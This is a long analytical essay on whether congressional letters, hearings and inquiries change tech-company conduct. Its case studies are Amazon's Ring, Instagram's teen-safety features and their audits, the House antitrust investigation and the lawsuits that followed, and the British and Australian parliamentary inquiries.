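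Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (October 2025) covered a second partnership, with Flock Safety, which runs licence-plate cameras across the United States. Police would have been able to send requests to Ring owners through Flock.

Ring also prepared to launch Familiar Faces, which recognises regular visitors by their faces. On 31 October, Markey asked Amazon to abandon it and to reply by 21 November. Amazon refused on the day of the deadline. Amazon (2025) said that the feature would be off until a camera's owner switched it on, and that customers expected it because other security cameras had it. When Markey asked how passers-by would consent, Amazon said that it reminded owners to follow the law.

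An optional feature normally does less harm than a default one, but here the person who turns it on is choosing for the people whose faces the camera scans. According to the same reply, 2,723 police departments were on the service, compared with 27 agencies dealing with homelessness, addiction, mental health and related needs. Ring had promised to recruit such agencies to reduce over-policing.

In February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement in which a network of cameras finds a lost dog. Many viewers thought it sinister. On 11 February Markey again urged Amazon to drop Familiar Faces (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026). Within two days Ring had cancelled its partnership with Flock, which Markey attributed to his "years of oversight" and the public backlash (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026).

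The evidence favours the backlash over Markey's letter as the reason Ring dropped its planned integration with Flock. The letter, sent that week, urged Amazon to end facial recognition, which Amazon kept. Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) notes that the advertised feature had nothing to do with Flock, and that Ring said only that the integration would take more time and resources than expected. Even so, Ring had just frightened its customers, which gave it an obvious reason to drop an unpopular plan, and it had not yet sent Flock any video.

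In September 2026, Amazon and Ring were trying to have a privacy lawsuit over Familiar Faces dismissed, according to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026). Ring's neighbourhood app has since reached Britain, where *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network* (Sampson, 2026) raised similar worries about police surveillance.

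Markey's record against the four tests is mixed. He can claim credit with some confidence for the clearer consent prompt and the end of forwarding, and perhaps some credit for the audit. These changes applied to all users. The largest concession, the end of police requests, did not last. The number of police departments on the service grew, which suggests that overall police involvement increased. However, the figures count agencies, not requests, and public requests are easier to scrutinise than private emails.

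### Why some letters did better than others

| Letter | Sender's formal power | Request | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune to Facebook, 2016 | Chair of the relevant committee | Detailed answers and records | Existing feature | Full reply, then no human editors |
| Schiff to Facebook and Google, 2019 | Chair of an unrelated committee | Unspecified further action | Existing business | Less promotion of anti-vaccine material |
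| Schatz and Brown to payment companies, 2019 | Minority members of the relevant committee | Caution about joining Libra | Unlaunched plan | All three withdrew |
| Markey to Amazon, 2019 to 2026 | Individual member | Answers, then specific commitments | Existing business and new features | Small reforms, several refusals |

The sender's formal power is a poor predictor of the results. Schatz and Brown could not issue a subpoena, yet they had the fastest apparent success, while Waters, a committee chair, could not stop Facebook from pursuing Libra. The results differed because Facebook had invented Libra and badly wanted it, while for Visa it was a side project that might endanger the main business. Legislators may therefore do better by writing to a company's partners, suppliers or advertisers than to the company itself, if those firms have more to lose from scrutiny than from withdrawing.

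It also seems easier to stop a plan than to change an existing business, but only if the company does not much want the plan. Visa gave up a project with no revenue, and Ring gave up an integration with no users, whereas Ring would not change its audio and encryption defaults. Familiar Faces was also still a plan when Markey first asked Amazon to abandon it, but Amazon thought that customers expected the feature, so dropping it would have put Ring at a disadvantage against rivals.

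Specific requests made the outcome easier to judge, though they did not clearly lead to more changes than vague ones. Schiff asked for further action in general, so Google could answer by listing what it had already done. Markey asked whether Ring would commit to particular defaults, so it was clear when Ring refused. A legislator who wants to know later whether a company complied should therefore make a specific request, though a vague one may be better for getting a quick announcement.

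### Refusals and forgotten letters

These four cases are famous because something happened afterwards, which makes them a poor guide to how often letters work. Suppose that legislators send technology companies 300 letters in a year. Twelve precede a notable change, but the companies would have made eight of those changes anyway, so the letters worked four times, or about 1% of the time. Someone who studied only those 12 letters would conclude that letters work a third of the time, even after correctly discounting the other eight. These numbers are invented, but studying only the famous cases does create this bias.

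Markey's exchanges with Ring give a rough idea of what the missing letters might look like, because he published the company's refusals as well as its concessions. His office reported that Ring refused three requests in 2022 for specific commitments on voice recognition, audio and encryption. Amazon then rejected his 2025 request to abandon facial recognition, and it was still defending the feature in court seven months after he repeated the request in 2026. None of the five requests succeeded. The sample is tiny, and it is biased because a senator campaigning against a company has reason to publicise its refusals, but it is probably closer to the usual experience than Libra is.

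Companies answered most of these letters. Amazon generally replied, sometimes on the day of the deadline, but still declined the request or left the awkward question unanswered. In 2019 it avoided Markey's question about facial recognition, and six years later it announced the feature. Counting replies would therefore overstate how often companies comply.

Legislators also write when a subject is in the news, when companies are already looking for ways to calm critics. Thune wrote the day after Gizmodo's story, Schiff during the *Guardian*'s investigations, Schatz and Brown four days after PayPal's exit, and Markey, in 2026, just after the Super Bowl. Some changes that look like responses to a letter would have happened without it.

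There is also a bias toward undercounting successes. Duffield argues that successful pressure on platforms can be hard to detect, because they make moderation decisions quickly and rarely explain them. Individual posts matter little to a large platform's revenue, so even a vague threat may be enough to get them removed. A list of successes would omit a letter that led a company to quietly remove a few hundred posts or to drop a product it had never announced.

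Researchers could get a better estimate by collecting every letter that a group of legislators sent in a given year, recording the exact requests, and checking each company's conduct a few years later. Reynolds and Maehr did only the first step, and their count would miss letters from individual members, such as Markey's to Amazon.

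## Hearings on teen safety, 2021 to 2026

Hearings are easier to study than letters because they are public and have fixed dates. A company usually knows the date in advance and can time an announcement around it. Much of the recent pressure over teen safety has been on Instagram, whose parent company, Meta, was called Facebook until October 2021.

| Date | Congress | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Senate hearing on Instagram and mental health, 30 September | Paused Instagram Kids, 27 September |
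| October 2021 | Whistleblower Frances Haugen testified, 5 October | Said within days that a "take a break" feature was coming |
| December 2021 | Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified, 8 December | Launched Take a Break, 7 December |
| January 2024 | Five technology chief executives testified, 31 January | Set stricter default messaging for under-16s, same month |
| September 2024 | House committee took up KOSA, the child-safety bill, 18 September | Launched Teen Accounts, 17 September |
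| September 2025 | Two Meta whistleblowers testified, 9 September | Announced content limits modelled on PG-13 films, October |

In four of the six rows, Instagram acted before Congress met. Some of this could be chance. Meta's *Timeline of tools, features, and resources to help support teens and parents* lists at least one new measure in more than half of the months between December 2021 and October 2025, so an announcement in the same month as a hearing is weak evidence that the hearing prompted it. The two announcements made the day before a committee met are harder to attribute to chance.

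### Instagram Kids

In March 2021, news leaked that Facebook was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13. Consumer groups and politicians asked it to stop, according to a notice from the privacy group EPIC, *Facebook Pauses Development of “Instagram Kids”* (2021). That September, the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research on teenagers, and senators announced an investigation. Instagram head Adam Mosseri paused the project on 27 September, three days before a Senate hearing. In *Pausing ‘Instagram Kids’ and Building Parental Supervision Tools* (2021), he still called the product "the right thing to do" and said he would use the time to demonstrate its value to parents and policymakers.

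PetaPixel's *Facebook is ‘Pausing’ Development of Instagram for Kids* (2021) reproduces a post in which Senator Edward Markey claimed some of the credit, writing that Facebook was "heeding our calls" but that a pause was insufficient. The senators' influence is hard to separate from that of the journalists and campaigners, who had been pressing for six months. The pause has lasted, and Meta's timeline, which runs to October 2025, lists no Instagram for under-13s. As with Libra and Ring's Flock integration, the company gave up something that had no users yet.

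It is unclear whether pausing the children's version of Instagram protected children. Mosseri argued that children already lie about their age to join, and that a supervised version would be safer for them. In December he told the Senate that Instagram had removed more than 850,000 accounts in three months because their owners could not show they were old enough. Researchers testing Instagram in 2025 still found videos of children who said they were as young as six. The pause did not help children who were already on Instagram, but a version designed for ten-year-olds might have drawn in many who would otherwise have stayed away.

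Facebook turned the project's planned parental controls into supervision tools for teenagers' accounts, which it launched in March 2022, as Mosseri had promised the Senate. Both the parent and the teenager had to opt in. By January 2024 fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram were using them, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in the NPR story *Instagram makes all teen accounts private* (Michigan Public, 2024).

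### Take a Break and the December 2021 hearing

Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had supplied the internal documents behind the *Journal*'s articles. According to Popular Science's *Here are all the changes Instagram promised Congress it would make*, the documents included research suggesting that Instagram harmed young girls' self-esteem, though Meta said critics had taken it out of context. *Instagram will soon urge teenagers to ‘take a break’ from the platform* (Pradeep, 2021) reports that within a week of her testimony, Nick Clegg, Facebook's policy chief, said Instagram would soon urge teenagers to take a break.

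Instagram had announced the idea before the hearings, in the week before Mosseri's post of 27 September, according to that post. On 10 November, in a message quoted by Fortune (2021), he said that a test had begun and that he hoped to launch the feature in December. The *Journal*'s articles and the senators' investigation may have prompted the feature, but the hearings probably influenced the launch date at most.

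Instagram's Take a Break feature suggested a pause when users had scrolled without stopping for a length of time they had chosen. Mosseri called it an "opt-in control", and Instagram sent teenagers notifications suggesting that they switch it on. He reported in the launch post, *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021), that in early tests more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them.

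In his written statement for the next day's hearing, *Testimony of Adam Mosseri* (2021), Mosseri said that everyone under 16 in the United States got a private account by default on joining. Under questioning from Senator Marsha Blackburn, he conceded that this applied on phones but not on desktop computers, according to Axios' *The four key moments from Instagram's Hill hearing* (2021). He also proposed an industry body to set standards for age checks, teenagers' accounts and parental controls, and said companies should have to meet those standards to keep some of their Section 230 protection. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, was unimpressed, saying that "self-policing based on trust is no longer a viable solution," as quoted by S&P Global (2021).

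Instagram kept several of the promises Mosseri made that week, but not all of them seem to have lasted. He told senators that Instagram was building a feature to nudge people who dwelt on one topic towards others. It launched for teenagers in June 2022, but researchers could not trigger it in 2025, even after spending 45 minutes to an hour on one topic.

### Almost nobody switched it on

For more than four years the public had only the 90% figure. A better one emerged in August 2026, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (NPR, via Michigan Public, 2026) reported an internal document showing that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used Take a Break. Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed the figure.

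The two numbers are compatible. If 20 in every 1,000 teenagers switch on a reminder and 18 keep it, 90% of those who switched it on have kept it, but 982 of the 1,000 have no reminder. A parent reading the launch post would not have guessed that so few teenagers had one.

Other measures were even lower. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, testified that fewer than 0.165% of teenagers both enabled the reminder and acted on it, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. The figures evidently measure different things, but by all of them at least 98% of teenagers did not use the reminder.

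Volichenko's team argued for turning the reminder on by default for younger teenagers, since people are far more likely to use a feature they would have to switch off. The team did not get approval. Volichenko told the jury that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," referring to Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). He also said he was told that his team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits.

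This is one former employee's account, and some of his answers to Meta's lawyer helped the company. Volichenko agreed that a tiny percentage still meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and he denied that Instagram's internal message about the tool's progress had been a sham. He said the team had met its goal, but the goal was not ambitious enough. Meta's own witness, Instagram director of product design Francesco Fogu, supported him on the main point, testifying that Instagram knew fewer people would use the tool if it was not the default, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

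Mosseri defended the result by saying that "most teens didn't want it". That may be true, but low take-up of an optional setting is weak evidence of dislike, because most people never change their settings. Among those who turned the reminder on, 90% kept it, which is some evidence that teens do want it, though people who turn on a reminder are unusually likely to want one.

The episode fits the earlier prediction that companies under pressure first make the changes that least affect their business. An optional reminder had little effect on Instagram's business because almost nobody used it, but Mosseri could still cite it to the Senate. Cayce Savage, one of the 2025 whistleblowers, similarly told senators that Meta's safety features were "inefficient and largely unused". Turning the reminder on by default would have had a much larger effect, and in 2022 the pressure on Meta was evidently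 too weak to make it do so.

### What became the default in 2024

Meta says it made Take a Break a default when it launched Teen Accounts in September 2024. But Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by researchers and child-safety campaigners, lists the feature as apparently discontinued. Its testers found no setting for it and never received a prompt to turn it on.

Meta probably replaced Take a Break. Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) announces a notification telling teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes each day, which the NPR story that week called a "revamped" version of Take a Break. The earlier feature counted a single stretch of scrolling, while the new one counts the day's total. This makes it more like Daily Limit, an older Instagram tool that told users when they had reached a total they had chosen.

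At the trial, Meta's lawyer pointed out that a teenager who opens Instagram many times a day for a few minutes would never have triggered the original reminder. A reminder based on total daily use reaches that teenager, but it no longer interrupts a first 45-minute session.

On paper, default restrictions now reach far more teenagers. Meta said in 2025 that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 kept them, but teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds can generally change the settings themselves, so the share of them who keep the defaults would be a better guide to what teenagers want.

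### Private accounts, 2019 to 2024

The record on private accounts is longer and shows more directly how the company weighed pressure against growth. A private account lets only approved followers see a user's posts, which makes it harder for strangers to find and contact a child.

*Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*, from the office of Senator Brian Schatz, describes a letter from five senators in early 2026. It cites a court filing alleging that in 2019 Meta considered making all teenagers' accounts private but decided against it after finding that this would "likely smash engagement". Some of the underlying messages appeared in a packet attached to Bridgette Norring's *Testimony* (2026) for a Senate hearing on 13 May 2026, held after that year's verdicts against social media companies. Norring's son died of fentanyl poisoning after, she says, Snapchat connected him with a dealer.

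The messages suggest that "finding" is too strong a word for 2019. The phrase about engagement was one employee's prediction in a chat. When a colleague suggested that "policy pressure" might be among the reasons for the change, the reply was "what policy pressure?" At least one person at Meta saw no such pressure at that point, which is small but direct evidence for the idea that companies respond to regulatory threat.

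The evidence for 2020 is firmer. Instagram planned to launch private-by-default accounts on 2 September. In August, staff estimated that the launch would cut daily teenage use by 2.2%, which one of them called "HUGE". According to a chat dated 24 August, the company had scrapped the launch because of growth concerns and given the product team time to find ways to limit the loss. The next month, someone on the growth side described two jobs, "Keep regulators away, keep teens engaged" and "Make teens safe", and said the growth team had capacity only for the first. Campaigners chose these extracts to make Meta look bad, and a few lines of chat can leave out a lot, but the order of events is clear enough.

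Instagram then made private accounts the default for new users under 16 in July 2021. The delay after the cancelled launch was therefore about ten months for those users, not four years, and Meta did not wait until 2024 to introduce privacy defaults. The senators' hearings began two months after the July change, so they did not cause it. By July, the Instagram Kids backlash had started, and a British code on children's data, which calls for high-privacy defaults, was about to take full effect.

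The 2024 change was smaller than it looked. Teen Accounts extended private accounts to everyone under 16, including existing users. But anyone under 16 in September 2024 had reached the minimum age of 13 after July 2021, when private accounts became the default for new users under 16. Those who gave their real age when they joined had therefore started with private accounts, so the extension mainly affected teenagers who had since gone public. The more important changes were that under-16s now needed a parent's permission to go public, and that new users aged 16 and 17 also started with private accounts.

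### Why Meta launched Teen Accounts

Under the rest of the package, teenagers could receive messages only from people they followed or already knew, a rule Instagram had announced for under-16s in January 2024. They also got the strictest content settings, the 60-minute reminder, and a "sleep mode" that silenced notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The package would probably affect around 100 million accounts, according to Axios' *Instagram overhauls teen accounts with sweeping privacy, age-verification changes* (2024).

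Mosseri told Axios that introducing teen accounts was a business decision, because earning "more trust from parents" would be good for business in the long run. He was blunter with the *New York Times*, saying that parents know what is appropriate for their children better than any "senator or policymaker or staffer or regulator", according to The Week's *Instagram rolls out teen accounts with new limits*.

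Concern about parents may explain some of the changes. Parents can take away a child's phone, and losing their trust is part of R, the losses a company can suffer without any new law. No federal law required the changes, and the rule that a parent must approve looser settings is consistent with a company worrying mainly about parents.

Meta's explanation doesn't fit the timing of the change well. Parents had much the same worries in 2020, when Meta cancelled private accounts, and in 2022, when it refused to make the reminder a default. By September 2024, 29 states had sued Meta and the Senate had passed KOSA. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Instagram’s Protections for Teens Reinforce the Need for Safety-by-Design Regulation* says Meta's denial that it was responding to legal and regulatory pressure is not credible. That seems right, but Meta also had less to lose from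 the change by then, because new under-16s had been getting private accounts for three years. It therefore needed less pressure to go further than it would have needed in 2020.

It is harder to say which kind of pressure mattered most.

Meta launched Teen Accounts the day before the House committee met to consider KOSA. ParentsSOS (2024), a group founded by bereaved families, called this an "attempt to forestall legislation". Jason Kelley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, told NPR that companies like Meta often adopt a bill's requirements so that the law won't force them to. Preparing a change to so many accounts presumably took months, though, and committees often announce such meetings only days ahead. The meeting may therefore explain the launch date, but the bill better explains the project itself. The committee advanced KOSA that month anyway,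 the Washington Examiner reported.

The state lawsuits put far more of Meta's money at risk than KOSA did, with possible penalties of nearly $200 billion. But the four states that went to trial first complained largely about what Meta had told the public in earlier years, and a new default in 2024 could not change those statements. When Mosseri called the low use of Take a Break "entirely moot" after 2024, Colorado's lawyer replied that Meta had changed the setting only after the states sued. New defaults could still help Meta argue that the court did not need to order any, so the lawsuits probably contributed to the 2024 change.

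Meta launched Teen Accounts first in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Teenagers in the European Union did not get them until December 2024, which counts against European law as the main cause of the launch, though regulatory complications might have slowed it there. British pressure later had some success. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported that after it made specific demands of several companies, Meta agreed to bring children's feeds on Facebook up to Instagram's level of protection.

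On 31 January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg apologised at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing to families whose children had died. The hearing is a weak candidate for the direct cause of a product launched nearly eight months later. *Mark Zuckerberg Lied to Congress. We Can't Trust His Testimony* (2026), a report by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, includes a transcript extract in which he told senators that under-16s already had private accounts by default and the most restrictive content settings. He did not commit to doing more in that answer.

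The 2021 hearings have a better claim to having influenced Teen Accounts, though indirectly. Blumenthal and Blackburn, who led the subcommittee that questioned Mosseri, later wrote KOSA. If the bill did most to produce Teen Accounts, the hearings mattered mainly because they helped produce the bill. This would also explain why they seemed to achieve so little at the time. In 2021 Meta could answer its critics with an optional tool. By the time it made protections the default in 2024, the senators' bill had passed the Senate.

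Some people think heading off KOSA would not be a bad outcome. Shoshana Weissmann of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the Washington Examiner that Instagram's voluntary change was clearly better than the bill. Critics also expect the bill to lead to age checks that would reduce users' privacy.

### Do the protections work?

The most detailed test of Instagram's protections is the Fairplay report from September 2025. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who later testified for the states, carried it out with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They started with 53 items on Meta's own list of teen safety measures, then dropped four that were not mainly about safety and two that they could not test properly, leaving 47.

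The researchers set up accounts posing as teenagers, supervising parents, and adults or teenagers trying to reach a child. They left the teenagers' accounts on the default settings and tested them in March 2025 and again in June and July. A feature got a red rating if it was no longer available or if a user could get round it in less than three minutes. Yellow meant it worked with serious limitations, such as being optional or reducing a harm without preventing it. Green meant it worked as described.

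| Purpose of feature | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks and Teen Accounts | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Meta's filters for abusive messages did not catch even phrases that Meta had used to advertise them, according to Horwitz, a Reuters reporter. In March an adult could message a teenager who did not follow them, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this by the summer. The quiet mode for night-time notifications worked, as did the rule that parents must approve changes to a child's settings.

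Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to TribLive. Meta has a point about the headline figure of 64% rated red. The researchers tested features from a list of past announcements, and nine of the 30 red features seem to have been discontinued, some perhaps because Meta had replaced them with something better. Without those nine, 21 of the remaining 38 features failed, or 55%, which is still poor. The count also gives a minor comment filter the same weight as private accounts, and the campaigners who published the report want Congress to pass KOSA. However, Meta chose the list, and a parent reading it would not have known that some of the features were gone.

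A second audit gives similar results. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* says that 51 of 86 features tested on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were broken, missing or buried too deep in the settings for a child to find. The failure rate was 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. The researchers did the work between December 2025 and June 2026 and used different criteria from the 2025 study, so the two Instagram figures do not show whether Instagram improved.

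The two changes that took longest to win were private accounts for new teenagers and the break reminder, both of which Instagram moved from optional to default. Private accounts counted as a success in the second audit because they protect users who never make a choice. The break reminder did badly because it only makes a suggestion, which a teenager can dismiss instantly.

Even the better defaults protect only users Instagram identifies as teenagers. When Meta launched Teen Accounts, it required teenagers who tried to use an account with an adult birthday to prove their age. It dropped the rule in March 2025 because it had not worked as well as hoped and had locked out some parents who shared devices with their children. Meta is now testing software that looks for teenagers whose accounts list an adult birthday. Both audits used accounts that declared a young age, so they do not measure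 how many real teenagers fall outside the protections.

Both audits tested whether features worked but did not measure harm, such as how often teenagers met strangers or saw posts about self-harm. Meta can measure this. According to Norring's packet, its own staff found that 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds were still receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram after the company restricted messages from adults in 2021. Asking the same question again and publishing the answer would show whether Teen Accounts had reduced that share.

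## Investigations and public inquiries

Most of what the public knows about Instagram's internal research came from a leak and lawsuits. Executives volunteered little of it at hearings, where each legislator gets a few minutes with a well-rehearsed witness. In Axios' *What the Big Tech hearings really accomplished*, Senator Brian Schatz called the hearings "a waste of time", though a Democratic aide pointed out that they make companies explain their policies under oath.

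In a long investigation, staff spend months requesting emails, memos and market data and interviewing customers and former employees, often in confidence. Lawmakers can then question executives about the evidence at hearings. Courts, regulators and lawmakers can use the resulting record years later, so a company that changes nothing during an inquiry may still face consequences from it.

### The House antitrust investigation

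In June 2019 the House Judiciary Committee opened a bipartisan investigation into whether Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were abusing their market power. According to *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic majority staff, the committee asked each company in September 2019 for financial details, analyses of market share and anything it had given antitrust agencies in the past decade. It also requested senior executives' messages about possible anticompetitive conduct and about acquisitions such as Instagram and YouTube.

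These were requests, not subpoenas, and all four companies missed the October deadline and new deadlines in December and January. In June 2020 staff shortened the list and asked again, in what they called a final effort to avoid subpoenas.

The committee collected 1,287,997 documents. Google supplied 1,135,398 of them, about 88%, while Apple supplied 2,246. Staff said they did not treat Google's volume as a sign of quality. The companies withheld documents they considered legally privileged and material connected to ongoing antitrust agency investigations. The committee rejected both reasons for withholding documents but had too little time left in that Congress to contest them.

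Staff also interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors and former employees. Some businesses refused to take part because they feared retaliation from the platforms they depended on. Others could speak privately, which a televised hearing would not have allowed.

On 29 July 2020 the committee published some of the companies' documents, and the four chief executives testified for nearly six hours. In one message, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook "can likely always just buy any competitive startups". The Technology Policy Institute's *Are the House Judiciary Committee's Hot Docs Evidence of Antitrust Harm?* summarises a paper by Sarah Oh, a fellow at the think tank, who thought the documents mostly showed fast growth and innovation. An incriminating email can dominate a hearing, but a judge still has to decide whether the company broke the law.

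The staff report, published in October 2020, recommended separating some of the companies' businesses, banning them from favouring their own products, and presuming their future acquisitions illegal. CSIS's *Breaking Down the Arguments for and against U.S. Antitrust Legislation* reports that in June 2021 the committee advanced six bills with provisions similar to many of these recommendations. A Senate committee approved two related bills in early 2022, one against self-preferencing and one on app stores. *Reining in Digital Competition to No Good End* (Gilman and Radic, 2023) recounts that neither reached a floor vote before that Congress ended.

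Supporters tried to attach the two bills to a spending package in December 2022. The Hill's *Big Tech bills left out of sweeping government spending bill* reported that the package included only less controversial measures. Wilson Sonsini's *Biden signed omnibus bill includes several pieces of legislation affecting antitrust* lists three: higher filing fees for large mergers, more control for states over where their antitrust cases are heard, and disclosure of foreign subsidies in mergers. Congress made enforcement slightly easier but did not change what a dominant platform may do.

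Apple made a notable concession without a new law. In November 2020, about six weeks after the report, it halved its App Store commission to 15% for developers earning up to $1 million a year. The report may have contributed, but Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had sued Apple over its commission that August, and the European Commission had been investigating the App Store since June. The change also cost Apple little, because small developers bring in only a small share of App Store revenue.

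### The lawsuits that followed

The government has since taken all four companies to court. Three of the cases have produced judgments.

| Case | Filed | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department v. Google (search) | October 2020 | Illegal monopoly, but no forced sale of the Chrome browser; both sides appealing |
| Federal Trade Commission v. Meta | December 2020 | Meta won in November 2025; the commission is appealing |
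| Justice Department v. Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 | Illegal monopoly, but no breakup |

The House investigation did little to bring about the first two lawsuits. Antitrust agencies were already investigating, which is why the companies had withheld some documents from Congress. The Justice Department sued Google only two weeks after the House report came out, which is too little time to build a monopoly case.

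The investigation may have had more influence through its staff. Lina Khan, one of the subcommittee's lawyers, became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in June 2021. Under her, the FTC rewrote its complaint against Facebook after a judge dismissed the first version, and it sued Amazon in 2023. But Khan was already known for her 2017 article on Amazon's market power, so she might have brought similar cases without working on the investigation.

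The Meta case also shows that an investigation's findings can become outdated. In 2020 the House Judiciary Committee concluded that Facebook competed more vigorously among its own products than with rivals. By November 2025 Judge James Boasberg thought that TikTok and YouTube competed directly with Facebook and Instagram, according to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. He wrote that whatever power Meta once had, the FTC had to show that the company "continues to hold such power now", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025). The FTC maintains that Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove threats, and was still pressing its appeal in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

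The government did better against Google, though it won much less than it wanted. In the search case, the judge imposed limits on Google's contracts that Bloomberg Government described as modest in *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google is contesting these limits and has asked the court to pause some of the remedies (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*). Both sides asked for an appeal hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

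In the advertising case, the government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and the software publishers use to sell their ad space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that the judge ordered only changes in conduct. Investors seem unworried. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had risen 45% in value since the search remedies ruling a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), although enthusiasm for AI explains part of the rise.

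Google's changes are therefore the result of litigation, and they came at least five years after the House began asking questions.

### The British inquiry into disinformation

The House of Commons' Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee opened an inquiry into "fake news" in January 2017 and restarted it after that year's general election. The inquiry became far more prominent in March 2018, when journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before the committee. In November 2018, legislators from nine countries questioned a Facebook policy executive, who sat beside an empty chair marked with Zuckerberg's name.

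That month the committee's chair, Damian Collins, learned that an American called Ted Kramer was visiting London. Kramer's company, Six4Three, was suing Facebook in California and held internal Facebook papers that a judge there had sealed. Collins sent a parliamentary official to Kramer's hotel with an order to hand them over. Kramer complied after officials warned him that he could face a fine or imprisonment. Parliament could put this pressure on Kramer because he was in London, whereas it had no way to force Mark Zuckerberg to testify while he stayed in California.

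On 5 December the committee published about 250 pages. The emails showed that Facebook had let some companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, keep access to data about users' friends after cutting off other developers. They also showed that in 2013 Zuckerberg had approved cutting off Vine, Twitter's video app, from Facebook's friend data. Facebook replied that Six4Three had selected the papers to tell one side of the story, and said it had never sold people's data.

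On 4 December, before the papers were public, Facebook dropped a rule that had barred apps on its platform from copying its core features. When the FTC sued two years later, it alleged that Facebook had done this because it expected the papers to bring scrutiny. If so, this is one of the clearest cases of an inquiry changing a company's conduct without any new law. But Facebook could have brought the rule back at any time, and it had already used it against the rivals that worried it most.

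The inquiry is loosely connected to later law. The committee's final report, in February 2019, called for a compulsory code of ethics and an independent regulator. Two months later the government proposed a legal duty of care for online platforms, enforced by an independent regulator. These plans became the Online Safety Act of 2023, which made Ofcom the regulator. Collins chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill and was briefly a minister responsible for the bill.

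However, the government had published its own internet safety proposals in October 2017, before the inquiry reported anything. Press coverage in early 2019 of the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material online, also increased the pressure for a law. The Act's strongest duties concern illegal content and children, and it does comparatively little about the political disinformation the committee set out to investigate.

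### Australia's social media inquiry

Australia went from inquiry to law much faster, but the inquiry seems to have influenced the law less. In May 2024 Parliament set up a joint committee on social media and Australian society. Its subjects included age checks, recommendation algorithms and Meta's decision to stop paying Australian publishers for news.

On 10 September, before the committee had finished its inquiry, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a law setting a minimum age for social media. The committee's final report, on 18 November, did not recommend one. Three days later the government introduced a bill to keep under-16s from holding accounts. A different committee examined the bill at a one-day hearing, and Parliament passed it by the end of the month.

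Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, nearly 2,000 times the maximum fine for a corporation in contempt of Parliament.

Meta voluntarily launched Teen Accounts while the inquiry was running, a week after Albanese's announcement. That was too soon for his promise to have produced them, but the inquiry and state leaders' calls for an age limit may have helped make Australia one of the first countries to get them.

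Meta asked Australia's Parliament to delay the bill barring under-16s from social media until the government had finished testing age-checking technology, and it began closing their accounts only days before the law took effect. No inquiry was likely to persuade a platform to remove these users voluntarily, because a company that acted alone would have lost them to its rivals. A change to default settings is easier for a platform to accept because it loses only some of its teenagers' attention.

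### What companies told parliaments

Inquiries also create a public record of companies' statements, which others can compare with their conduct. Steve Wood, a former regulator, made this comparison for Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024). He searched records from 2017 to 2024 of the British and European parliaments and the US Congress. The most revealing statements concerned Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, the rules on children's data that took full effect in September 2021.

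The companies had raised concerns about the code in 2019, while it was still a proposal. They became more positive as they began to comply. A TikTok executive told MPs in September 2020 that the code was "already changing our business operations". In 2021 another TikTok executive told US senators that the company had "voluntarily implemented much of" the code in America. Snap told the same hearing that it was looking at ways to apply the code in other countries.

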